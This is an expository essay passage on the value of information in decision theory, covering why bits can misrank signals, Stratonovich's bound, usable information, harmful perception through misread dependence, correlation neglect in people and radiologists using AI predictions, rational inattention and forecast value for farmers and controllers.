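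This guarantee comes from the rules of the forecasting game, not from the logarithm. Suppose the driver forecasts only the hidden car, still with log loss, and her forecasts count only when the truck is braking. The common-sense forecaster can't see the truck, but she knows which occasions count, so she always announces a 60% chance of a car cutting in and loses 0.97 bits on average each time the truck brakes. The perceiving forecaster sees the brake lights but ignores what they mean, so she announces 15% and loses 1.74 bits on average. The truck brakes a tenth of the time, so perception alone is worth about −0.077 bits per occasion. When the stakes depend on the observable state, perception alone can be harmful even if loss is measured in bits.

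### A signal with more bits that saves less

The driver loses more from one kind of mistake than from the other. Bits might measure a signal's value better when every mistake carries the same loss. Suppose a state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an agent guesses it and loses 1 if wrong. Without a signal, its risk is 0.5. It can choose one of two signals. The noisy signal always reports a value, which is wrong 10% of the time. The patchy signal reports nothing 40% of the time and is otherwise correct.

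| Signal | Information (bits) | Risk with the signal | Loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | $1-0.47=0.53$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Patchy | $1-0.4=0.60$ | $0.4\times 0.5=0.2$ | 0.3 |

The patchy signal carries more bits but prevents less loss. Therefore, no increasing function of bits, linear or not, can measure how much loss a signal prevents, because it would rank the patchy signal higher.

Entropy and error rate weight certainty differently. After the noisy signal, the agent is 90% sure. Its chance of error has fallen by four fifths, from 50% to 10%, but it still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, nearly half of what it started with. Going from 90% to 100% sure therefore counts for a lot in entropy, and the patchy signal makes the agent fully certain 60% of the time. For an agent that only has to guess, going from 90% to 100% prevents one error in every ten guesses.

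Another agent might want that certainty. Suppose it can either bet on the state, winning 1 if it is right and losing 20 if it is wrong, or not bet. With the noisy signal, a bet is right 90% of the time and loses 1.1 on average, so the agent doesn't bet and the signal is worth nothing to it. With the patchy signal, it bets whenever it gets a report and gains 0.6 on average. Since each signal is better for some agent, Blackwell's theorem implies that neither is a garbled copy of the other.

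Jiao and colleagues' argument for bits doesn't cover this case, because their theorem applies only to targets with at least three values. Bits rank the signals wrongly even in a symmetrical problem with two states, the simplest kind of decision.

### The most that a given number of bits can save

The number of bits does still limit what a signal can save. In the 1960s Ruslan Stratonovich, working in the Soviet Union, asked how large a fall in risk an agent could get from any signal at all with at most $R$ bits about the state. Kamatsuka, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information*, write the answer in terms of losses:

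$$V(R)=\min_u\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,u)]\;-\min_{P(u\mid y):\;I(Y;U)\le R}\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,U)].$$

The first term is the risk without a signal. In the second, the signal recommends an action $U$, and we find the pattern of recommendations that gives the lowest expected loss using at most $R$ bits about the state. Other kinds of signal can't achieve a lower loss with the same number of bits, because the agent works out its action from the signal, and the action can't carry more bits about the state than the signal did. Data compression solves the same mathematical problem to make the most faithful copy of a picture or sound with a given number of bits.

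For the agent that guesses between 0 and 1, the limits are:

| Bits available | Fewest possible errors | Most that can be saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 31.6% | 0.18 |
| 0.53 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 7.9% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.50 |

The noisy signal reduces expected loss as much as any signal with 0.53 bits could. The patchy one reduces it by 0.30 when 0.42 was possible, because its bits go toward certainty that a guesser doesn't need. The table also shows diminishing returns. The first tenth of a bit can reduce expected loss by 0.18, and the last 0.4 of a bit by only 0.08. Kamatsuka and colleagues prove that $V$ is concave in this way for every loss function when information is measured in Shannon's bits.

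For the lane change, an ideal signal would be a lamp that lit up only when the truck was braking and the hidden car was keeping its lane. It would be lit 4% of the time, carry 0.24 bits, and save the driver the whole 0.04. Seeing the truck gives the driver more information, 0.47 bits, but saves nothing.

*Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case* (Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe, 2024) derives a formula for the smallest mean-square error an agent can achieve when it estimates a number from a given amount of information. If the number has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smallest possible root-mean-square error after $R$ bits is $\sigma\,2^{-R}$, so each further bit can at best halve the typical error. The paper proposes evaluating forecasting programs by estimating how many bits the available data hold about the target, then comparing each program's error with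 the smallest error possible for that many bits.

One application used bits to estimate the smallest possible error in predicting daily changes in the price of Bitcoin between January 2019 and January 2021. The predictions drew on up to 20 days of past changes in up to five currency pairs. The estimate of the bits is exact only for normal distributions and is otherwise too low, and Bitcoin's price makes extreme jumps more often than a normal distribution would predict. Too low an estimate makes the smallest possible error look larger than it is, so the calculated error isn't a firm limit in this application.

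A rougher limit needs no optimization. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, show that if an agent loses 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, learning something with $I$ bits about the answer lowers its risk by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,I}\approx 0.59\sqrt{I}.$$

For the patchy signal, this bound is 0.46, close to the exact limit of 0.42. For a driver guessing whether the hidden car will cut in, the truck's 0.09 bits give a bound of 0.18, which is no help because she would be wrong only 15% of the time without looking. The bound is more useful when the number of bits is tiny. Xu and Raginsky apply it to the minimum excess risk, the extra errors that a learning program makes because it doesn't know the parameters behind its examples. As the number of examples grows, the parameters hold fewer additional bits about the next outcome, so these extra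 errors must also shrink toward zero.

All these limits are upper bounds on a signal's value. When losses are bounded, a signal with few bits can't reduce the agent's expected loss by much, but one with many bits may not reduce it at all, for example if it perfectly reports something the agent has no use for.

Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, also describes a lower limit, for an agent that uses its information as badly as possible. An agent that did the opposite of what the noisy 0.53-bit signal suggested would be wrong 90% of the time. The upper limit is concave and the lower one convex, so together they form an S. Psychologists use a similar curve to describe people who avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, and Belavkin suggests that the value of information may explain this behavior. So far, the argument for this explanation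 rests on mathematics and the similarity of the curves.

### Compressing data for a particular decision

Stratonovich's function assumes that someone who knows the state can design the signal. More often, an agent has data that are only related to the state, and more than it can store or transmit. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the *information bottleneck* for such cases. It replaces the data $X$ with a summary $T$ that keeps few bits about $X$ but as many as possible about the target $Y$. Machine-learning researchers have used it to group similar items and to study neural networks.

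The method measures both the cost and the benefit of a summary in bits. Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, keep bits for the cost, since storage and transmission do come in bits, but measure the benefit as the expected value of sample information for whatever loss the user has. They minimize

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,\text{EVSI}(Y;T),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a unit of saved loss is worth in bits. With log loss on $Y$ the second term is $\beta\,I(Y;T)$, and the original method returns.

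Their algorithm starts from a random rule for summarizing the data and repeats three steps. It works out what each summary implies about $Y$, calculates how often each summary occurs, and then reassigns each data value to summaries, giving more probability to those that are common and lead to low expected losses. No step makes the total worse, but the algorithm can get stuck at a rule that is better than similar rules but not the best overall.

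In their numerical example, the data and the target each take three values and the summary only two. Kamatsuka and Yoshida compare two summaries that keep the same amount of information about the data, about 0.36 bits. These are the probabilities of assigning each value of the data to the first summary:

| Value of the data | When bits measure the benefit | When squared error does |
|---|---|---|
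| 1 | 20% | 34% |
| 2 | 96% | 99% |
| 3 | 78% | 94% |

With squared error, the algorithm nearly merges the second and third values, whereas with bits it keeps them further apart. A sensor designer with a fixed transmission budget would therefore discard different details depending on how the receiver will use the data.

### Information that an agent can use

So far the agents have had unlimited time to think. An army that intercepts its enemy's encrypted messages has, in Shannon's sense, nearly all the information in the originals, because it could recover them with unlimited computation. But it may still learn nothing from the messages before the battle.

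Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt mutual information to such agents. (The first author is Yilun Xu, not the Xu of the lane change.) They describe an agent by the set $\mathcal{V}$ of forecasting rules that it is able to apply. Its uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss that any rule in the set achieves, and usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers it:

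$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y)\big]\;-\;\min_{q\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid X)\big].$$

If the set contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the formula gives how much linear regression reduces the variance.

Gottwald and Braun give an example in which two fair coins are tossed and $Y$ is whether they show different faces. Together, the coins carry one bit about $Y$. An agent whose rules can use only one coin gets no usable information, because either coin alone leaves the chance that they differ at 50%. If someone else compares the coins and tells the agent the result, the agent has one usable bit.

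Computation can create usable information, but processing a signal never increases its Shannon mutual information with anything else. By that measure, decrypting a message gains nothing. Usable information can also differ with direction. Modern cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. An agent with limited computing power can predict such a function's output from its input, but not its input from its output.

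Usable information is never negative because Xu and colleagues require that an agent can always ignore the signal and forecast as it would have without it, and they pick the agent's best rule by its true expected loss. A signal can, however, leave the perceiving driver worse off, because she ranks her policies by the wrong probabilities.

The guarantee holds only on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure that scores single cases, and these scores can be negative. If the truck brakes but the hidden car keeps its lane, a driver with correct probabilities scores −1.09 bits, because seeing the truck brake lowered the driver's probability that the car would keep its lane from 85% to 40%.

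*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends this idea to the internal representations of learning systems, which may contain a great deal of information about $Y$ in a form too complex for a simple program to read. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers the shortest description of some data that an observer with limited computing time could use. One part of the description is a program that captures the data's regularities, and its length is the data's *epiplexity*. The other part is whatever still looks random to the observer. A string of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and a lot of this apparent randomness, which fits the intuition that it contains nothing to learn.

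All of this adjusts bits for what an agent can compute, but it doesn't address Howard's complaint, because it still scores forecasts by log loss. An agent with limited computation would face the same reversal when choosing between the noisy signal and the patchy one.

### What people look for when they search

Psychologists have asked which measure people follow when they choose what to find out. In most everyday problems the same question scores highest on all the measures, so experimenters have to construct cases where the measures rank the options differently, as they do for the noisy and patchy signals.

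Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience Matters*, used a computer to search for cases in which looking at one feature would reduce classification errors more, but another feature scored higher on a rival measure, such as the expected number of bits. They ran three experiments on these cases. In the main one, people learned to sort pictures of artificial plankton into two species by guessing and being corrected, then chose one feature to look at before classifying a new specimen. People mostly chose the feature that would reduce their errors more. When the experimenters gave the probabilities in words and numbers instead of letting people learn from examples, this preference no longer held in the same way.

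Decision theory recommends minimizing errors if all errors are equally bad. *Information search with situation-specific reward functions* (Meder and Nelson, 2012) tested whether people adjust when some errors are worse than others. Participants were paid more for correctly identifying one species than the other, so the feature that was best for accuracy was no longer best for earnings. People who had learned the categories from plain feedback kept choosing the accurate feature even when it earned them less. Those who had learned with unequal payments chose the profitable feature, but they tended to stick with it after the payments became equal, when it was worse for both accuracy and earnings. People seem to have learned which feature was useful during training and not reassessed its value for the new task.

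Markant and Gureckis (2012), in *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?*, gave people a game in which some observations mattered more to their winnings than others. In two experiments, people's choices fit a rule of reducing uncertainty about the hidden state, regardless of the stakes, better than a rule that included the stakes. The structure of the task may explain part of the difference from the plankton studies. A person who gets one look before one classification can easily learn which look prevents mistakes. In a long search, it is much harder to work out how each observation will eventually affect winnings, and reducing uncertainty is a simpler goal.

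## Whether observing more can make an agent worse off

Good proved that free information can't make an agent worse off on average, yet the driver in Xu's example is safer if she doesn't look at the truck. Both results are correct because Good's theorem uses the probabilities the agent believes, while Xu finds that looking has negative value under the true probabilities.

The perceiving driver reasons correctly from the false assumption that trucks and hidden cars behave independently. She expects looking to lower her loss by 0.07 per occasion, consistent with Good's theorem, but it raises her loss by 0.02. She would accept an extra loss of 0.05 to see the truck, and would then incur both that loss and the 0.02 from looking.

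A driver who sees the same brake lights and knows what they imply about the hidden car stays in her lane, so the lights alone do not cause the harm.

### Whether the comparison is fair

One might object that Xu's comparison is unfair to the seeing agent. The blind agent knows how $X$ and $Y$ depend on each other and the seeing agent ignores it, so perhaps the seeing agent does worse only because it lost that knowledge, and not because of what it observed.

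Perception can have a negative value under Xu's definition even when observing does no harm. Suppose somebody glues two coins together so that they always land alike, and offers a bet that pays 3 if they land differently and costs 2 if they match. An agent that knows about the glue declines. An agent that thinks the coins are independent expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so it accepts and loses 2 every time. Seeing one of the coins first doesn't change its decision, because it still gives the other coin even odds. By Xu's definition, perception alone is worth −2 here, but the agent would also lose 2 without looking.

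The lane change example still holds despite the objection. For a driver who never knew that the truck and the car were connected, looking also raises the risk from 0 to 0.02, so its value is still −0.02. Her ignorance did no harm while she couldn't see, because good opportunities are too rare to justify changing lanes blind, whether or not the two vehicles are connected. Seeing the brake lights removes the only reason she knew for staying in her lane, and she doesn't know that the connection is another reason to stay.

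An engineer should choose the baseline according to what the camera replaces. If a car's cautious default came from accident statistics, it already reflects the dependence, and Xu's blind agent is the right baseline. If nobody took the dependence into account, the fair baseline is a blind agent that also ignores it.

### Misreading a signal

An agent can also misunderstand what a signal means. In *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, Braghieri (2023) imagines a driver outside a German parking garage with two signs, *Einfahrt* (entrance) and *Ausfahrt* (exit). A driver who knows she can't read German looks the words up, but one who wrongly thinks she can may drive in through the exit and hit an oncoming car. Like Xu, Braghieri has the agent act on its own beliefs but uses the true probabilities to evaluate how well it does.

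For two states and two possible signals, Braghieri proves that a misreading is harmless in every decision exactly when the agent's belief after each signal lies between the true prior and the correct new belief. In the weather example, with "sunny" and "cloudy" merged into "not rainy", the chance of rain is 30% beforehand and 72% after a rainy forecast. Someone who moves only to 50% after a rainy forecast underreacts but can't be worse off for having heard it, whereas someone who jumps to 95% can be. Suppose he is offered a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 4 if it doesn't. He would decline it without the forecast, but after a rainy forecast he accepts, and his average return is 0.72 × 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.40.

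An agent that shifts its beliefs in the right direction after an observation, but not far enough, is not made worse off in expectation, because each action's expected loss is linear in the probabilities. If a small shift is enough to make a new action look better than the old one, then the correct belief, which lies further in the same direction, favors the new action even more.

The perceiving driver seems to be a counterexample, since she doesn't overreact to anything. She leaves her estimate for the hidden car at 15% and raises her estimate for the truck from 10% to certainty. But her loss depends on the truck and the car together, and her belief about the pair doesn't lie between her old belief and the correct new one. A less alert driver who moved both estimates halfway to their correct values would give the good combination a probability of 22% and stay in her lane.

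A signal can also be worth more to an agent with false beliefs than to one with true ones. The umbrella man who thinks it rains on 60% of days has a risk of 65. If he hears the original forecast and applies Bayes' rule to his mistaken prior, his risk falls to about 29. The forecast lowers his risk by 36, compared with 7 for a man with the right prior.

### What other people's choices reveal

People often ignore what others' actions say about what those others know. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this mistake into a model of behavior in games. Each player correctly predicts how often the others take each action, but underestimates how far those actions depend on private information. A number $\chi$ between 0 and 1 measures the neglect. After seeing an action $a$, the player's belief that the other has information $t$ is

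$$(1-\chi)\,P(t\mid a) + \chi\,P(t).$$

A player with $\chi=0$ applies Bayes' rule correctly, and one with $\chi=1$ learns nothing from what others do. Miettinen (2009) notes in *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* that such players have the marginal distributions right. Xu's perceiving driver, who corresponds to $\chi=1$, also has them right.

In Eyster and Rabin's example, a used car has a fixed price of \$1,000. Half of all cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone. The rest are worth \$2,000 to the seller and \$3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which kind he has, so he agrees to sell only lemons. A buyer who sees no connection between his willingness to sell and the car's quality values it at \$1,500 and agrees to buy. She pays \$1,000 for a worthless car half the time and gets no car the rest of the time. In general, a buyer thinks a car offered for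 sale is worth \$1,500$\chi$, so she buys if $\chi$ is above two thirds.

The lane change also has a threshold. A driver with neglect $\chi$ who sees the truck brake puts the chance of a car cutting in at $0.6-0.45\chi$, and she changes lanes if that is below 50%. Ignoring just over 22% of the dependence is therefore enough for her to make the same mistake as if she ignored all of it.

Eyster and Rabin also prove that the neglect makes no difference when no player's payoff depends on what the others know. This matches Xu's special case in which the loss depends only on what the agent can see.

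Eyster and Rabin designed the model mainly to explain the *winner's curse*, the tendency of auction winners to pay too much. In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson reported auctioning jars of coins or paper clips, each worth \$8, to classes of MBA students in Boston. In 48 sealed-bid auctions, the students' average estimate of a jar's value was \$5.13, but the average winning bid was \$10.01. The winner is usually someone whose estimate was far too high, and a bidder who understood this would bid less. Some students may have enjoyed winning, so the auctions alone don't prove that they overbid because they failed to understand this. But Eyster and Rabin also tested their model on data from several experiments on auctions, trade and voting. With one exception, any $\chi$ between 0 and 0.6 fit better than $\chi=0$, which is standard game theory.

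### Counting the same evidence twice

Xu's driver overlooks a connection between what she sees and what she can't see. An agent can also overlook a connection between two sources. Enke and Zimmermann, in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate a number from the reports of four computers, A to D, each of which drew a noisy signal. One group saw all four signals. The other saw A's signal and three reports, which averaged A's signal with B's, C's and D's respectively.

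Both groups had the same information, because anyone can undo the averaging. If A says 100 and the three reports all say 150, then B, C and D must each have drawn 200, and the best estimate is 175. Averaging the four visible numbers gives 137.5, because A's signal then counts for 62.5% of the result instead of 25%. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's neglect from 0 (the correct estimate) to 1 (the plain average):

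| Version of the task | Median neglect, overlapping reports | Median neglect, separate signals | Average earnings (overlapping / separate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.68 | 0.05 | €10.25 / €12.92 |
| Stakes three times as high | 0.65 | 0.02 | €19.17 / €24.58 |
| Simpler task | 0.00 | 0.01 | €12.52 / €11.60 |
| Trading in a market | 0.69 | 0.04 | €19.40 / €19.33 |

The individual versions had 47 people per group and the market 144. Neither higher stakes nor ten rounds of practice helped. A simpler task removed the typical error, so most people seem able to allow for overlap once they notice it. A statistical model with two types of participant put 17% in a nearly error-free group and 83% in a group with an average neglect of 0.79.

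The participants earned less than people who saw the signals separately, but this doesn't show that the reports left them worse off than having no reports. If the four signals are equally noisy and A's alone has an expected squared error of 1, the correct estimate has an error of 0.25 and the plain average of the reports has an error of 0.44. Someone who ignored the overlap completely would therefore still get three quarters of the possible improvement over A's signal alone.

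Pure repetition, by contrast, can make an estimate worse if the agent mistakes it for new information. Suppose an agent averages two independent signals, and the average has an error of 0.50. If the agent then hears the first signal again from another source and averages it in as a third, the error rises to 0.56.

### Radiologists with a prediction from an AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for these errors among professionals. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities for various abnormalities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion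 of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best statistical combination of human and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' own predictions about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists'. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced the gap between the radiologists and the specialists by 4%.

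AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and hurt when it was unsure. To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted models of how a radiologist arrives at a probability $p$. The best one was roughly

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.26\,(\text{evidence from the AI}) + 0.88\,(\text{log odds from own reading}).$$

Someone who correctly combined her own reading with the AI's prediction would give both a weight of 1, and would count as evidence from the AI only what it added to her reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same image.

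Too little weight can't do harm by itself, for the same reason that timid beliefs are safe, but ignoring the overlap can, because it can make evidence count in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist thinks it 50% likely after reading an X-ray, and the AI's estimate is 25%. Because 25% is above the base rate, it looks like a reason for more suspicion when taken alone, and with the weights above she raises her estimate to 57%. But if the AI usually gives a higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious to her, its 25% is a reason for less suspicion, and she should have lowered her estimate.

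Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by how an update that ignored the overlap would compare with the correct one:

| Update that ignores the overlap | Share of cases | Change in gap from specialists after seeing the AI | Estimated change with correct updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too large | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
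| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes almost cancel, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

Free information can mislead anyone in a single case, so one wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. But Good's argument also applies to each signal separately, so acting correctly on a signal can't do worse than ignoring it, averaged over all the cases in which it arrives. If an agent does worse on average over thousands of readings than it would have by ignoring them, that is evidence of a mistake.

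The gap from the specialists is an imperfect measure of that loss, because it can grow even when a radiologist updates correctly. If she rightly moves from 10% to 40%, her average gap rises from 0.42 to 0.48, because her estimate is now further off for the 60% of patients who are healthy. The last column of the table is better evidence, since it shows that correct updating would have reduced the gap in all three groups.

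Given how the radiologists behaved, it was best to leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who didn't see its prediction. If the radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment, it would have been best to show it to them much more often. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to generative AI, which can do more than supply a probability.

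### Declining free information on purpose

The driver and the radiologists did not know that looking would make them worse off. Some philosophers and statisticians describe agents who foresee the harm and decline free information, even though there are no other players to react to what they learn. These agents depart from standard expected utility theory, either in their beliefs or in how they treat risk.

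Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed the first kind in 2008. An agent who knows too little to settle on one probability may use a set of them. Suppose the agent can bet on a fair coin that somebody has already tossed out of sight, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails, for an expected gain of 0.5. Next to it lies a bent coin, whose chance of heads $b$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody offers to tell the agent whether the two coins show the same side.

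If the coins match, the chance that the fair coin shows heads is $b$, and if they differ it is $1-b$. Whichever the agent hears, its probability for heads changes from exactly 50% to the whole range from 0 to 100%. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call this *dilation* and note that it conflicts with Good's result. An agent that chooses the action with the best worst case will now refuse the bet, because it loses for some values of $b$, so the agent gives up an expected gain of 0.5 by listening. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, partly because this avoids dilation.

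The agent could listen and bet anyway. That plan has an expected gain of 0.5 for every value of $b$, so an agent that can bind itself to a plan loses nothing by listening. The problem arises when the agent knows it will reconsider afterwards. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under several plausible decision rules, and they say that how to treat sequences of choices is likely to be disputed. Others would reject the set of probabilities in favour of a single one. An agent that puts the bent coin's chance of heads at 70% bets if the coins match and declines if they differ, and for that agent the report is worth 0.25.

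The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the second kind of agent, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that it can be rational not to look when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the likely gain. For example, suppose an investor values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting it. A venture pays \$100 if it is sound, as 90 in 100 are, and nothing otherwise. She values the venture at $100\times0.9^2=81$ dollars, so she chooses it over a safe account that pays \$70.

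A free report is gloomy about 10 of the 90 sound ventures and 2 of the 10 unsound ones. After a gloomy report, the venture is worth $100\times(10/12)^2\approx69$, so she switches to the account. Before reading, she can see this coming. She would get at least \$70 with a chance of 92% and \$100 with a chance of 80%, which she values at

$$70\times0.92^2+30\times0.80^2\approx78.$$

That is less than 81, so she prefers not to read the report. An investor who maximizes expected money would read it and invest regardless, since the average return is \$83 even after an unfavorable report.

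She too could read the report and stick to her original plan, if she trusted herself. Some take her refusal as a reason to reject this attitude to risk. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) accept that the attitude can lead an agent to refuse evidence, but they don't think this refutes it. They argue that if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even as a way to have accurate beliefs. The dispute is over whether a rational agent may have preferences that it expects to overrule later. Neither case helps to explain the perceiving driver, who has precise probabilities, minimizes expected loss and wants to look.

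### When attention has a price

So far, looking has been free. As Campbell-Moore and Salow remark, gathering and processing evidence almost never is. The economist Christopher Sims made this the basis of a theory, *rational inattention*, in papers of 2003 and 2006. In one common form of it, an agent pays a price $\lambda$ for each bit it takes in about the state, and chooses what to attend to so as to minimize

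$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,U)]+\lambda\,I(Y;U).$$

Suppose an agent has to guess whether a state is 0 or 1, with even odds. A wrong guess adds 1 to its loss, and each bit of information it takes in about the state adds $\lambda$. Its expected total loss is lowest when its error rate is $1/(1+2^{1/\lambda})$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the best error rate is 20%, which takes 0.28 bits and gives an expected total loss of 0.34. The total would be 0.50 if the agent either observed nothing or learned the state for certain.

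An agent sometimes does best to observe nothing. In the lane change, where a good opportunity comes 4 times in 100, a driver who could get information about both vehicles should ignore them and stay in her lane if acquiring each bit of information reduces her payoff by more than about 0.22.

Xu links his negative value of perception to Sims's theory of rational inattention because raw data may not be worth acquiring for an agent that can't process them. Under both accounts, a driver may do best to keep her eyes off the truck. But a rationally inattentive driver correctly interprets whatever she pays attention to, so the information can only help her, apart from the effort of attending to it. If attention took no effort, she would look and be no worse off. The perceiving driver already takes in everything about the truck without effort, and doing so still raises her loss.

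Cheaper sensors and faster processors help an agent when information takes too much money or time to gather and process, but an agent that misreads information needs a better model of what it implies. Until it has one, it may be safer without the information. The radiologists spent only about 4% longer on a case when they saw the AI's prediction, so presenting the prediction faster would have done little for their accuracy.

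## Whether more accurate predictions are worth more

Even an agent that interprets forecasts correctly may gain nothing when they become more accurate. Meteorologists explain why with the *cost-loss model*. Somebody can pay a cost $C$ to protect herself against bad weather, or risk a loss $L$ that the protection would have avoided. If the chance of bad weather is $p$, going unprotected has an expected loss of $pL$, so she should protect herself whenever

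$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The market trader's threshold is 25/100, or 25%, and the umbrella man's is about 53%.

Suppose that the weather service issues only two forecasts. Out of 100 days, 25 have a "rainy" forecast and 18 of those are wet, while 75 have a "not rainy" forecast and 12 of those are wet. The service can afford one improvement. It could split "rainy" into "certain rain", for 13 days that are all wet, and "showers possible", for 12 days of which 5 are wet. Or it could split "not rainy" into "sunny" and "cloudy", as in the original forecast. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0:

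| Forecasts | Average squared error | Trader's risk | Umbrella man's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rainy" and "not rainy" | 0.151 | 18.3 | 23.0 |
| "Rainy" split in two | 0.130 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| "Not rainy" split in two | 0.140 | 16.1 | 23.0 |

Splitting "rainy" improves accuracy twice as much as the other split, but it is worth nothing to the trader. She covers her stall at a 72% chance of rain, and she would also cover it at 42% or 100%. The other split helps her because she then covers her stall on cloudy days, as she does with the original forecast. The umbrella man prefers the split of "rainy".

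Squared error makes more sense for a service with many customers than for a single customer, who has only one threshold. If the customers all stand to lose the same amount and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss falls in proportion to the drop in squared error. This follows from Frankel and Kamenica's result that weighting every threshold equally gives a multiple of the variance.

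### A trial with farmers

Farmers in India have to decide which crops to plant, and how much, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. Farmers in some villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival well before the rains.

Farmers who found the forecast worse than they had expected cultivated less land and spent less on some inputs, such as seed and fertilizer. Those who found it better than they had expected spent more on inputs. Farmers also changed which crops they grew, which affected how they fared after the season. In other villages, the researchers instead offered insurance against a late monsoon. The insurance protected farmers financially but didn't help them fit their planting to the coming season.

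An average over all the farmers would hide part of the effect on spending, because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

### Forecasts for a controller

Unlike the trader, whose choice is all or nothing, a small drone's autopilot can vary its thrust by any amount, so even a slightly better wind forecast can improve its control a little. But two equally accurate forecasts can differ in value.

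Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control*, define the *prediction power* of a forecaster as the lowest expected total cost that a controller can achieve without the forecasts, minus the lowest it can achieve with them. This is the expected value of sample information, extended to a long series of decisions. They calculate it for systems in which the state $x_t$ changes according to

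$$x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the control action and $w_t$ a random disturbance such as a gust. The cost of each step is quadratic, $x_t^\top Q_t x_t + u_t^\top R_t u_t$, so large deviations and large corrections are both expensive.

The best action has two parts. One responds to the current state, and the other, $\bar u_t$, compensates in advance for the disturbances that the controller expects. The prediction power depends only on the second part:

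$$\text{power} = \sum_t \operatorname{Tr}\big(M_t\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(\bar u_t \mid \text{what is known without forecasts})]\big).$$

The covariance measures how much the forecasts make the action vary, and the matrix $M_t$ measures how fast the cost rises as the action moves away from the best one. If the forecasts never change $\bar u_t$, they have no power. The size of the forecast errors doesn't appear in the formula.

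In Lin and colleagues' example, an object moves along a line. At each step its position changes by a tenth of its velocity, and a push of size $u$ changes its velocity by $0.1u$. The controller aims to minimize the sum of the squares of the position, the velocity and the push. Two independent disturbances, each with variance 1, change the position ($w_1$) and the velocity ($w_2$). The controller has only one push to respond to both. Solving the equations shows that the best push is proportional to $w_1 + 1.73\,w_2$, so the controller needs a forecast of only that combination.

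Suppose two forecasters both reduce the squared error for each disturbance from 1 to 0.75. The first forecasts the disturbances independently. The second forecasts their sum well but gives almost no information about their difference.

| Forecaster | Squared error for each disturbance | Share of variance explained in $w_1+1.73\,w_2$ | Cost saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasts | 0.75 | 25% | 1.0 |
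| Mostly forecasts the sum | 0.75 | 46% | 1.9 |

Without forecasts the cost is 37.3 per step, so neither saving is large, but one is nearly twice the other. (Lin and colleagues write that the independent forecasts have more power, but their own formula and matrices give the figures above.)

In another example, the more accurate forecaster has no advantage. It reports two separate numbers about coming disturbances, while the other reports only their weighted sum. The first can predict each disturbance better, but the controller would calculate the same sum from its two numbers, so both forecasters lead to the same actions.

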